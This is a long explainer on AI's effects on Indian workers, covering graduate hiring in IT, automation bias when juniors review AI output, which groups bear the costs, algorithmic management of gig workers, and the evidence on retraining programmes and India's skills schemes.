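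In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations. That estimate controls for anything that affected a whole company, such as a lost contract. Employment of young software developers was nearly 20 per cent below its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

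Employment in this age group is sensitive to changes in hiring. About a quarter of the people in a four-year age band grow out of it every year, so if employers stop hiring graduates, the number employed falls quickly even when nobody loses a job. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), which follows 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, found the same mechanism. After 2022, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with those that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

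The timing makes AI's effect hard to isolate, because American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and overhiring during the pandemic is a rival explanation here too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found the decline after they excluded technology firms. But a company short of money might cut its junior programmers and keep its junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI, and controlling for company-wide conditions wouldn't remove that difference.

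Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that chatbots had average effects close to zero on earnings and hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, according to whether their employers encouraged the tools. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Workers said the chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time. In the United States, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab also found in 2025 that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived.

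These results can all be true. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 per cent of an occupation and their number falls by 16 per cent, the occupation loses only 1.3 per cent of its workers, a drop that an average can easily hide. Studies that follow people who already have jobs also miss graduates who never got one. The American payroll data are the better evidence on young people in exposed jobs specifically. The Danish surveys show that companies can give most of their staff a chatbot and change very little, but they ended before AI agents could do a day's work unaided.

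Pokharna cites the payroll study in his argument about India, where nobody has published an equivalent. The fund that runs India's compulsory retirement scheme for formal employees publishes new enrolments by age and industry, but not by occupation. A researcher could see that companies had enrolled fewer 23-year-olds, but not whether the missing hires would have been programmers or receptionists.

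### Graduate hiring in Indian IT

The best Indian evidence is what the big IT companies report about "freshers", the Indian term for new graduate recruits. Industry experts told CNA they fear a later shortage of experienced staff unless companies and universities do more to develop young people. However, the latest figures don't clearly show that entry-level jobs are disappearing.

According to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), India's five largest IT services companies grew by about 16,000 people between April and September 2026, compared with about 3,000 in the same months of 2025. Infosys hired 8,000 freshers. Wipro had hired only 1,000 but planned to at least match last year's 7,500 by March. Intake can vary widely between quarters. HCLTech hired 1,056 freshers in one quarter and 6,136 in the next, according to Prokerala's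 *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

For three of the companies, the graduate intake can be compared with the change in total staff over the six months. The last column shows the difference, assuming that none of the new graduates had left by September.

| Company | Graduates who joined | Change in total staff | Implied change among everyone else |
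|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | about 24,000 | +13,537 | about −10,500 |
| Infosys | about 8,000 | about +4,500 | about −3,500 |
| HCLTech | 7,192 | +3,158 | about −4,000 |

The workforces of all three companies became more junior over those months, the opposite of what CeRAI's researchers fear. Graduates tend to join in the summer, and TCS had made only 25,000 offers for the whole year, so the second half will probably look different. Still, mid-career workers may be under the most pressure. Neeti Sharma, head of the recruitment company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. Many of them would have become the next reviewers and supervisors.

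Graduate hiring looks much worse over a longer period. TCS hired about 100,000 freshers in the year to March 2022, four times this year's offers. Infosys hired 85,000 that year, about 50,000 the next and 11,900 in the year to March 2024. Most of that fall came before AI could reliably write more than short pieces of code, so AI is unlikely to have been the main cause. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both automation and over-hiring after the pandemic.

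Demand is the other rival explanation. Sudeep Kunnumal, the head of human resources at TCS, says the company hires according to what its clients want. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects the five companies to grow their staff by 3 to 4 per cent this year, roughly in line with revenue growth of 2 to 4 per cent. This suggests that they still need about as many people as before for the same revenue.

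But weak demand and AI partly overlap as causes. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure on prices from AI alongside economic uncertainty and geopolitics. If a client insists on paying 20 per cent less because a company's engineers now use AI, the company's revenue falls and it may hire fewer graduates. Its managers could honestly blame weak demand for that decision.

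### Juniors who check AI's work

According to Deshmukh, one remedy in the white paper is to have junior staff supervise AI and correct its mistakes instead of doing the routine work themselves. This is attractive because companies need people to check AI anyway, but awkward because people used to learn the job before they checked work.

Some work is easy to check even for people who couldn't do it. Anyone can see whether a customer can log in after a password reset. It is harder to notice that the AI gave the new password to a fraudster, because the record of a successful fraud may look normal. The dangerous mistake in a contract is often an omission, which a reviewer will miss without knowing what should be there. Automated tests can catch code that gives the wrong answer, but they don't always catch code that is insecure or impossible to maintain. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants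 who used AI did worst on debugging, a skill that code reviewers need.

In a radiology study, experience gave people checking a machine's work considerable but incomplete protection from its mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

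In an invented example of contract review, AI makes a mistake in 20 of every 1,000 contracts. A reviewer who learned the work by hand catches nine in ten of these mistakes and misses two. A novice who catches four in ten misses 12. If a better AI makes only two mistakes per 1,000 contracts, the novice misses about one, and the company is safer than it was with the expert and the old AI. For routine contracts, improving the AI may therefore do more than improving the reviewer, but only if the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot and no more expensive. The novice would also see only two mistakes in every 1,000 contracts, too few to learn much from.

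Experts may need practice too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed, but it is a reason not to assume that skills last once acquired.

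A better version of the remedy would have trainees do some of the work unaided before they see the AI's answer, but this would take longer. The insurance query used earlier takes seven minutes by hand and 1.7 minutes on average with AI. A trainee who handles 100 queries with AI therefore needs 170 minutes, or 276 if she does 20 of them by hand. The employer is unlikely to persuade the insurer to pay for the extra 106 minutes of training.

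### Companies that have redesigned junior jobs

A few companies have begun to redesign entry-level jobs. IBM, which had already handed most routine human-resources tasks to AI, said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, had rewritten the job descriptions. Junior developers would spend less time on routine code and more with customers, and junior HR staff would step in when the chatbot failed and correct its answers. These changes are very close to what CeRAI's researchers suggest.

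The American law firm Ropes & Gray has addressed the cost more directly. Its first-year lawyers have a target of 1,900 billable hours, and a pilot scheme that began in 2025 lets them count about 400 hours of learning and experimenting with AI towards it. The firm gives up fees it could otherwise charge clients for those hours. A firm with wealthy clients and highly paid partners can afford this more easily than an outsourcing company in Chennai that competes on price.

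By contrast, Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India, planned to hire 15,000 to 20,000 freshers in 2025, up to twice as many as the year before. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar, argued that AI makes beginners productive sooner. The customer-support study partly supports him, but it doesn't show that beginners who become productive quickly also become experts.

None of the three has published evidence that its juniors learn as much as earlier ones did. A large Indian employer could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning new recruits either to check AI's work from the first day or to do a share of that work by hand first. After a year, it could give both groups unfamiliar cases to handle without AI, and AI-written work with planted mistakes to check. TCS or HCLTech, with several thousand graduates joining in a single quarter, would have more than enough recruits.

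## Who bears the cost

CeRAI's researchers think several groups, including new graduates, will bear more than their share of the cost of AI. The white paper ends with a distributional analysis, which examines who gains and who loses from a change, whatever its overall effect. The Hindu headlined its report "AI's costs fall unevenly across workers". According to Deshmukh, who summarises that report, the researchers also contrast formal with informal workers, cities with villages, small firms with large ones, and work in English with work in regional languages.

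In most of these pairs, the workers AI is most likely to displace are different from those who would be hurt most by losing a job. Caste, which is not on Deshmukh's list, raises the same problem. Upper-caste graduates hold a large share of the jobs in IT, finance and business services, so they may be among the first to lose work, but they are also more likely to have savings or a relative who can find them another job.

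### Formal and informal workers

AI threatens formal office workers more directly than informal ones, because a chatbot can answer a bank's emails but can't sell vegetables from a cart. Formal workers have more protection when they lose their work, while a street vendor who loses her customers gets no compensation. Under Indian law, an employer who dismisses a worker for economic reasons after at least a year's service generally owes about 15 days' pay for each completed year, so a support agent with four years' service would get about two months' pay. The rule excludes most managers, and unions have accused IT companies of pressing staff to resign, which avoids the payment.

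Many salaried workers have less job security than their job titles suggest. In the government's 2023–24 labour force survey, about 58 per cent of regular wage employees outside agriculture had no written contract.

Informal workers can also be hurt when AI displaces other people. UNDP (2025), the United Nations' development agency, warns that formal workers who lose their jobs may have to move into informal work, where they compete with the people already there. For example, if 500 riders share 10,000 delivery orders a day, each makes 20 deliveries. If 50 former call-centre agents join them and orders don't increase, each rider makes about 18 deliveries and loses 9 per cent of her income.

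It is unclear how many displaced office workers would move into informal work. Unemployment in India is higher among graduates than among people with little schooling, partly because graduates' families can support them while they wait for a suitable job. The pressure on informal pay may therefore come slowly, and mostly from people who can't afford to wait.

In the foreword to NITI Aayog's roadmap on informal work, Debjani Ghosh writes that most reports on AI focus on white-collar professionals, with little attention to how it could serve informal workers. An opinion article from the Kautilya School of Public Policy expresses concern that AI companies are already taking informal workers' know-how. Workers in Delhi, Nagpur, Chennai and elsewhere record their manual work to train robots, as the factory workers in Karur do. They may be paid for the recordings, but they are unlikely to have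 any claim on later income from robots that use their techniques.

### Cities and villages

Office jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in cities, so most of the early displacement should be urban. Makhana Mornings' *India's AI skills challenge looks different across cities and villages* (2026) covers a study that maps the urban-rural difference by occupation. The study shows where the exposed jobs are, but it doesn't measure actual AI use or future layoffs.

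The larger risk for villages is missing the benefits of AI. A basic internet connection is no longer the main obstacle. In a government survey in early 2025, about 83 per cent of rural households had internet access at home, compared with 92 per cent of urban ones. Computers are much scarcer. In 2017–18, the government found that about 4 per cent of rural households and 23 per cent of urban ones had a computer. A farmer can ask a chatbot about a crop disease by voice on a phone, but preparing accounts or checking a long contract that way is very awkward.

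Some of the urban losses will also reach villages, because migrants send money home. A family that relies on a son's call-centre salary can lose much of its income even if no one in the village has used AI.

AI has created some rural work, though it may not last. Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays villagers to record speech in their own languages, which AI developers need as training data. In 2023 it paid at least $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, but limited each person to about $1,500 so that others could have a turn. That is a windfall for a poor household, but Karya deliberately doesn't offer the work as a career.

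### What AI costs a small firm

According to IANS, CeRAI's researchers call "the economics of AI access itself" a distinctively Indian influence on how much of a job AI takes over. The price of a model is only part of the cost of using AI. A company also has to connect the model to its records, adapt it to its rules, test it and keep it working when the records or the model change. Most of this work costs about the same whether the company handles a thousand queries or a million.

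Let F be the yearly cost of integration, N the number of queries, b the labour each query saves and v what the AI charges for it. The company's yearly gain is

N × (b − v) − F

Suppose an integrated system costs 5 million rupees a year plus 2 rupees per query, and saves 10 rupees of labour per query. The alternative is a narrow tool with a subscription of 12,000 rupees a year. It saves only 4 rupees per query, because a worker has to copy information in and out by hand.

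| Queries a year | Yearly gain from the integrated system (rupees) | Yearly gain from the narrow tool (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −4,840,000 | 68,000 |
| 1 million | 3 million | about 4 million |
| 10 million | 75 million | about 40 million |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever integration is expensive. The small firm is right to choose the narrow tool, which gains it 3.40 rupees per query. The largest firm gains 7.50 rupees per query from the integrated system, which is the better choice only above about 1.25 million queries a year.

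The researchers want public investment to make the most advanced AI affordable. In this example, that would help the wrong firms. If the running cost fell by half, the largest company would gain another 10 million rupees, while the small firm would still lose 4.82 million on the integrated system. Sharing the cost of integration would help small firms far more. If 1,000 of them used the same accounting software and its developer connected the AI once for all of them, each would pay 5,000 rupees and gain 155,000. AI agents that write software should also make integration cheaper, and may help small firms more than any subsidy.

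Adoption so far fits this account. IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026) covers a survey by Nasscom and Krisp, a voice AI vendor. Finance, telecoms, online retail and travel lead adoption because they have many calls and repetitive work, and so a large N in the formula. Even among the organisations surveyed, 31 per cent had reached limited production and only 13 per cent had scaled voice AI across several kinds of customer contact. The Takshashila Institution likewise names implementation costs and process changes among the reasons adoption is slow.

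Small firms, meanwhile, get tools like the chatbot described in Webindia123's *Microsoft India and Samhita-CGF launch multilingual AI chatbot for small businesses* (2026). Microsoft and the Indian foundation Samhita-CGF introduced it on 20 November, after a 60-day training programme, to help owners use AI in their daily operations. Such a chatbot can give a shopkeeper advice, but it does far less than a system that reads her stock records and reorders goods.

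Workers in small firms may keep their jobs longer because their employers can't afford to automate. But if a large competitor uses AI to cut prices, a small firm can lose orders and then have to cut staff. Those workers would lose their jobs because of AI that their own employer never had, so a survey of firms that adopted AI would not include them.

### English, Hindi and both at once

The best models now handle written text in the major Indian languages nearly as well as in European ones. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored about 90 per cent on a translated multiple-choice exam in Hindi and 89 per cent in Bengali, compared with 91 per cent in Spanish. Newer models are stronger, so writing in Hindi probably gives a worker little protection from automation.

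AI models were weaker on knowledge of Indian life. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, a set of about 2,300 questions on Indian culture in 12 language varieties, including Hinglish, the everyday mix of Hindi and English. GPT-5 scored about 35 per cent, but a low score was likely because OpenAI had kept only questions that its strongest earlier models mostly failed.

Speech is harder, especially the nuanced or mixed-language conversations that concern CeRAI's researchers. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number the speaker said. In 2021 the organisers of an Indian speech-recognition challenge reported a rate of about 32 per cent for their baseline system on speech that mixed English with Hindi or Bengali. In early 2026 Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, reported about 19 per cent for its system on natural speech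 in ten widely spoken Indian languages.

These were different tests, so the fall from 32 to 19 doesn't measure progress. The rate can also exaggerate the problem, since a transcript may count as wrong for spelling "payment" in Hindi script instead of English. Still, at a 19 per cent error rate, a 12-word request would be transcribed without errors only about 8 per cent of the time if errors were independent. A language model can often work out what a garbled sentence means, but it can't recover a policy number that was transcribed incorrectly.

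Some systems fail before they transcribe anything. Makhana Mornings' *A voice assistant can stumble at the language-identification step* (2026) explains that the software has to identify the language before it can pass the recording to the right model. A caller who asks "Mera claim reject kyun hua?" (why was my claim rejected?) has used three Hindi words and two English ones, so no single language is the correct choice.

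Poor accuracy protects workers only while employers care about it. In the Nasscom and Krisp survey, more than a third of organisations already supported at least three Indian languages in production, and 61 per cent reported saving over 20 per cent on each eligible interaction. Neither figure measures how often callers gave up. Global suppliers are also catching up. Salesforce, an American maker of business software, added Hindi to its voice agent only in June 2026 and planned to support seven Indian languages, according to Business Today's *Salesforce to add 7 Indian languages as enterprise AI adoption gathers pace* (2026).

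Language also affects the price of AI. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Indian scripts tend to need more tokens than English. When OpenAI introduced a more efficient system in 2024, its sample sentence took 24 tokens in English, 31 in Hindi and 45 in Telugu, so the Telugu version cost nearly twice as much to process as the English. Under the previous system, the Telugu version took 159 tokens, almost six times as many as the English version took then. The extra cost has fallen a great deal, but a small firm that serves Telugu speakers may still have to pay it in addition to its other costs.

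Business Standard's *Namaste AI* (2026) presents local-language AI as the key to wider adoption and a narrower digital divide. That is probably right for customers, but the same improvement removes one of the main reasons employers still need Telugu-speaking support agents.

### Pay when the easy work is gone

Counting jobs would miss some of the largest effects on the people who keep them, a point the white paper itself makes, according to Webindia123. Deshmukh reports that the paper acknowledges existing surveys can't show whether new roles, such as the AI escalation specialist, are secure or paid by the piece.

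Who benefits from AI could depend on the type of contract. For example, an agent who earns 20 rupees per query and spends six minutes on an average one would make 200 rupees an hour. If AI took over the easy queries and the rest took her 24 minutes each, she would make 50 rupees an hour at the same rate, for harder work. On a monthly salary, she would lose nothing. Either way, she would keep her job, and her employer could describe it as more skilled.

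India's labour force survey records whether employees have written contracts, paid leave and social security, but its occupational groups are too broad to identify the new roles. Adding a few detailed occupation codes and a question about payment per task would cost little.

### What gig workers already experience

Delivery riders and app-based drivers have been managed by software for years. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 others with a stake in the industry. Kumar used to work at the food-delivery company Zomato.

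They found that the apps widen access to work and make platforms more efficient, but are opaque by design, produce unequal outcomes and don't pay proportionately for extra work. Bonus thresholds can make pay disproportionate. If a rider earns 30 rupees per delivery and a 200-rupee bonus at the twentieth, she makes 570 rupees for 19 deliveries and 800 for 20. The company's software determines whether the twentieth order reaches her, and if it doesn't, she can't tell whether demand was low or the app sent the order to someone else.

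According to ANI, the workers' two main complaints were unclear pay calculations and having no human to contact when the app suspended them or a dispute arose. Many assumed that an operations manager was deciding their orders and bonuses. A worker who believes this may spend time trying to find and persuade a manager who does not exist.

They were less afraid of losing their jobs. One warehouse worker laughed at the idea of a robot that could dodge potholes and climb stairs. In the "dark stores" that supply rapid grocery deliveries, staff follow instructions on handheld devices for where to go and what to pick. A worker there told the researchers that people could speed up when orders rose. He meant this as an advantage over machines, but speeding up also makes the work more intense.

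Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common a problem is, but larger studies have found similar problems. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, cites a 2024 survey by the research group Paigam of 10,000 ride-hailing and food-delivery workers in eight cities. Paigam found that 83 per cent of the drivers worked more than ten hours a day. IT for Change also describes platforms that sort workers into tiers by performance and let those in higher tiers choose their time slots first. A rider who falls ill for a week can drop a tier, be left with quieter slots and then struggle to regain her tier.

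Kumar and Narayanan judge such systems partly by the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequality only if it benefits those who are worst off. A tier system that raised average earnings would fail that test if it left new or sick riders worse off. They propose combining automated decisions with a human who answers for them. They also propose a "Unified Worker Interface", a digital identity that would let workers take their ratings and work history from one platform to another and receive social security directly. Portable ratings would give highly rated riders more bargaining power, but bad ratings might also follow riders to a new platform.

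### Monitoring at offices and warehouses

Similar software is spreading to ordinary workplaces, and its effects seem to depend on the country. Policy Circle's *Invisible bosses* reports that a 2024 study by the ILO and the European Commission found few ill effects of algorithmic management in France and Italy, but poorer work quality in India and South Africa. The study used cases from logistics and healthcare, so differences between the chosen workplaces could explain part of the contrast. Europe's stronger unions and labour law could plausibly explain the rest. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, based on workers' accounts from several sites including Indian customer service, also names regulation, management priorities and workers' influence as factors in how the software affects work.

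AI monitoring may not even help the employer. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains Come at a Cost* (2025) describes Cornell University experiments in which people complained more and performed worse under AI surveillance. In one, groups thought up fewer ideas for a theme park when they believed an AI was monitoring them than when they believed a person was. But the participants had little at stake, and an Indian call-centre agent with rent to pay might tolerate the surveillance and work faster. That would look like a success in the company's figures while the agent bore the stress.

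Many Indian workers like using AI. Arvind Khandelwal, an administrative assistant, told the British Safety Council that he first used it when he had five hours to summarise a white paper for an executive. Other workers said they had less repetitive work and had learned new skills. These workers chose when to use AI, whereas a delivery rider can't turn off the software that assigns her orders. That difference in control probably matters more than whether someone works in an office.

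### Software engineers

Software engineers have more choice than riders, but AI can still make their work more intense. An engineer who spends six hours a day writing code and two reviewing it might use AI to produce three times as much code. If each piece takes as long to review as before, she now spends six hours of the same eight-hour day looking for mistakes in code she didn't write.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye observed an American technology company of about 200 people for eight months and reported in February 2026 that staff with AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked across more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Their evidence comes from only one company in the United States, and engineers at Indian outsourcing firms may have even less control over their pace, because a foreign client sets the deadline and can shorten it once it knows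 they are using AI. If Desikan is right that the benefits go mainly to senior developers in the Global North, many Indian engineers will have to work faster without being paid more.

### Blame for the machine's mistakes

The white paper also leaves open who should be held responsible for errors, which matters most to people whose job is to check AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A claims reviewer who reviews 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, she will see six wrong decisions that day, and any she misses will be recorded under her name.

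Liability law mostly concerns what a company owes its customer. It may do little for the reviewer, whose employer can compensate the customer and then discipline or dismiss her. Protecting her would take a rule governing her employment, for example that an employer can't penalise a reviewer for missing an error unless it gave her enough time and information to find it.

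## Reskilling and moving workers into new roles

CeRAI's researchers end the white paper by recommending that India keep encouraging the spread of AI, invest in research on its own labour market, and pair adoption with "structured worker-transition pathways", as quoted by IANS. Faster adoption would probably make some job losses happen sooner, so the case for the first recommendation depends heavily on the third. Retraining has usually been expensive and helped people only a little, and India has kept poor records of who benefited from its own schemes.

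### What the researchers leave open

The research proposed in the white paper would show which tasks suit automation and where people are still needed, according to Webindia123. It would need data on workers' tasks and the time they spend on each, which India's labour force survey doesn't collect.

The same report says the researchers' pathways are aimed at employers and include training and reskilling. Kamakoti had promised broader retraining that would equip workers for other sectors. A bank may retrain a loan clerk to check an AI system's decisions because it needs someone to do that, but it has no reason to pay for her to train as a nurse. Employers can therefore handle moves within a company, but someone else has to fund moves between industries.

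Deshmukh adds that the researchers consider it an open question whether companies will redesign junior careers or hire fewer juniors. If employers may not train their own future experts, it seems optimistic to rely on them to retrain workers they are letting go.

None of the press accounts of the white paper explains how workers would support themselves while they retrained, who would find them jobs or who would pay.

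### What a pathway needs, and who could pay

An effective reskilling programme has to identify the workers at risk, teach them skills employers want, support them financially while they retrain, and get them into new jobs.

Exposure to AI is a poor guide to which workers need help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 300 occupations on how well their workers could manage a change of job. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million also had above-median capacity to adapt. A retraining programme open to everyone in that quarter would make about 70 per cent of its offers to people relatively able to cope without it. An Indian programme would have to distinguish a software engineer with savings from a data-entry clerk who supports her parents in a small town, even though their exposure scores may be similar.

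Income is the part of reskilling that planners most easily forget. India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, sets up a "re-skilling fund". An employer who dismisses a worker for economic reasons must pay 15 days' wages into the fund, which passes the money to the worker but does not provide a course. Workers whose employers press them to resign get nothing from the fund.

Suppose a support agent who earned 25,000 rupees a month needs six months to retrain. Half her old pay for that time comes to 75,000 rupees. If the course costs 40,000 and help with finding a job costs 10,000, the total is 125,000 rupees. The fund covers a tenth of that. For 100,000 such workers a year, the full cost would be 12.5 billion rupees. The central government approved 88 billion for its Skill India Programme over the four years to March 2026, so retraining these workers would take more than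 half of the programme's average annual budget.

It would be fairer for the industry to pay than the state, because most Indian taxpayers, including those who pay tax only on goods such as soap or petrol, are poorer than the average software engineer. Singapore charges employers a levy of 0.25 per cent of wages, up to a ceiling, to support training. If India's 5.8 million technology and outsourcing workers earned 800,000 rupees a year on average, the same rate without a ceiling would raise 11.6 billion rupees, close to the cost in the example. Unlike a charge on each dismissal, a levy on everyone's wages gives employers no reason to disguise dismissals as resignations. However, it makes labour slightly more expensive and so makes AI slightly more attractive, and companies that keep their staff would help pay for those that don't.

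India already has a subsidy that could help place retrained workers. Under a scheme that began in August 2025, employers can claim up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional worker they hire, normally for two years. The maximum is 12 per cent of a 25,000-rupee monthly salary. But the subsidy only covers hires that increase a company's workforce, so an employer who replaces one worker with a retrained one gets nothing.

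### What retraining usually achieves

Economists distinguish passive policies, such as unemployment insurance, from active ones, such as retraining and help with job searches. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* traces active policies in the United States back to a 1962 law under which the federal government retrained 1.9 million people in about a decade. Men typically learned to be machinists, car mechanics or welders, and women learned clerical and administrative work. Clerical work must have looked like a safe choice at the time, but it is now among the work most exposed to AI, which shows the risk in choosing occupations for other people to train for.

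Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* provides the broadest recent evidence, combining 56 randomised American studies. Randomisation matters because people who sign up for training tend to be more motivated than those who don't, and might have done better without it. Being offered a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place.

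Offering places to 100 people would therefore cost $1.3 million and put two or three more of them in work. At $1,000 a year for each person offered a place, the extra earnings would take 13 years to match the cost. The government recovers more than half of its money through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. An Indian government would recover less, because many of its trainees would earn too little to pay income tax and would not have been receiving unemployment benefit before the training.

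Anthropic would benefit if the public believed retraining could solve the problems its products cause, but results this modest hardly help the company. Work Shift, which covers the review, notes that many experts think countries can't retrain their way out of disruption from AI.

The average for poorer countries is about the same. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, reviewed randomised trials in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) and found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, fewer than three got a job they would not otherwise have found.

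Some programmes do much better than average. Sector-specific programmes train people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, such as IT support or medical assistance, and usually involve those employers in designing the course. Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined randomised trials of several such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that they raised earnings by roughly 10 to 40 per cent. Much of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than from more people in work.

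One of them, Year Up, gives young Americans without degrees six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, with a stipend throughout. It comes closest to a complete pathway into work in the American evidence. It cost about $28,000 per participant, twice as much as the average programme, but raised earnings by roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year. Employers who took the interns paid more than half the cost, which suggests one answer to who should pay for such training.

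These programmes are hard to copy at scale, partly because they choose their trainees. Staff screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, then admit some of the suitable ones by lottery. This allows a fair comparison between suitable applicants who got in and those who didn't, but the results are little guide to how the training would work for a 50-year-old typist whom the programme would have turned away. The number of good vacancies in a city also limits how many people a programme can train before its graduates compete with one another.

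### Retraining workers exposed to AI

No randomised trial has yet tested retraining on people who lost work to modern AI. The closest evidence comes from two studies, with seemingly conflicting findings, of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the law behind most publicly funded job training in the United States.

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched about 108,000 training spells with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations more exposed to AI, trainees later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Many of these workers had jobs similar to those of the Indian workers CeRAI's researchers worry about. A co-author told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers were among the most common exposed occupations in the sample.

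The gain is almost $5,900 a year, or about 15 per cent of what the average trainee had earned before. That is nearly six times the effect in Anthropic's review, but part of the difference probably comes from the study's design. Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in every quarter they observed, before and after the programme, so the average leaves out anyone who finished a course and found no job. The study therefore can't show whether training helps people find work. Caseworkers, rather than a lottery, also decided who got training, and they may have picked the people most likely to succeed.

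Trainees who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general. In the current version of the study, which runs to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and secondarily to courses in skills that complement AI.

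American employers were also very short of staff in those years. In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the benefit came largely from the most recent years, when the job market was tightest, and suggested that a certificate counts for more when companies have fewer applicants to choose from. An AI shock that put many people out of work at once would create the opposite conditions.

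In the second study, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion from 23 million records of participation in WIOA programmes. They scored each person from −1 to 1, with half the weight on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved fewer routine tasks. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 27 per cent of participants went back to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. The improvements were mostly in pay, and some of them may have been people recovering from an unusually bad spell.

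The two results conflict less than they appear to, because only about 5 per cent of the participants in the second study received any training. The rest mostly got help with job searches, as the comparison group did in the first study. Jacobs and Canedy therefore studied a system that retrains few people, and Hyman and colleagues studied those few. The studies also measure different risks. Older software could automate routine tasks, but Jacobs and Canedy point out that a worker who moves to less routine work could end up more exposed to AI.

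The study found the best results in employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships. This fits the trials of sector-specific training, although apprentices may have been stronger candidates to begin with. Apprenticeships made up just 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Older participants did worse, which matters for the Indian testers and maintenance engineers with five to twelve years' experience who now seem most at risk of layoffs. These workers are not old, but they have mortgages and school fees and can't easily start again on a trainee's pay.

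Applying American advice to move into less exposed work directly to India would be risky. An American office clerk can become a dental assistant or a lorry driver and earn a living wage. In India, much of the recent job growth that Ahmed and colleagues mapped was in farming and low-skill work, where AI is no threat but pay is low. If success meant only moving to a less exposed occupation, a call-centre worker who became a vegetable seller would count as a success even if they earned less.

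### India's skills schemes

The government's main scheme for short vocational courses is the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY, the Prime Minister's skills development scheme), which began in 2015. In December 2025 the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, published an audit of the scheme's first three phases, which ran until 2022 and had a budget of about 145 billion rupees. PMKVY had certified about 11 million people against a target of 13.2 million.

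Nearly half of those certificates went to people who already had the skill and took a short assessment to prove it. Such a certificate may help a bricklayer, but it doesn't prepare anyone for a new occupation. About 5.6 million people earned theirs through short-term training or special projects, and 2.3 million of them, or 41 per cent, found placements.

Even a 41 per cent placement rate is weak evidence of what the training achieved, because some trainees would have found work without it. If 38 in every 100 would have, the training helped only three more find jobs, which would be typical of the programmes McKenzie reviewed. India has no national comparison group to show how many would have found work anyway.

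The auditors also had trouble confirming who the trainees were. In the second and third phases, more than nine in ten records had zeros, blanks or "null" in place of a bank account number, even though the scheme was supposed to pay successful trainees a small reward. When the auditors emailed a sample of trainees, over a third of the messages bounced. Only 171 people replied, and most of these replies came from the same address or from the training companies. The skills ministry responded that it now verifies identities electronically and checks attendance by face recognition. These checks should reduce fraud, but they don't measure whether trainees got better jobs.

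The scheme's fourth phase added courses in AI, robotics and other new technologies, but the ministry stopped tracking placements, which had been the main measure of success in the first three phases. The ministry said it wanted to leave trainees free to choose their own careers.

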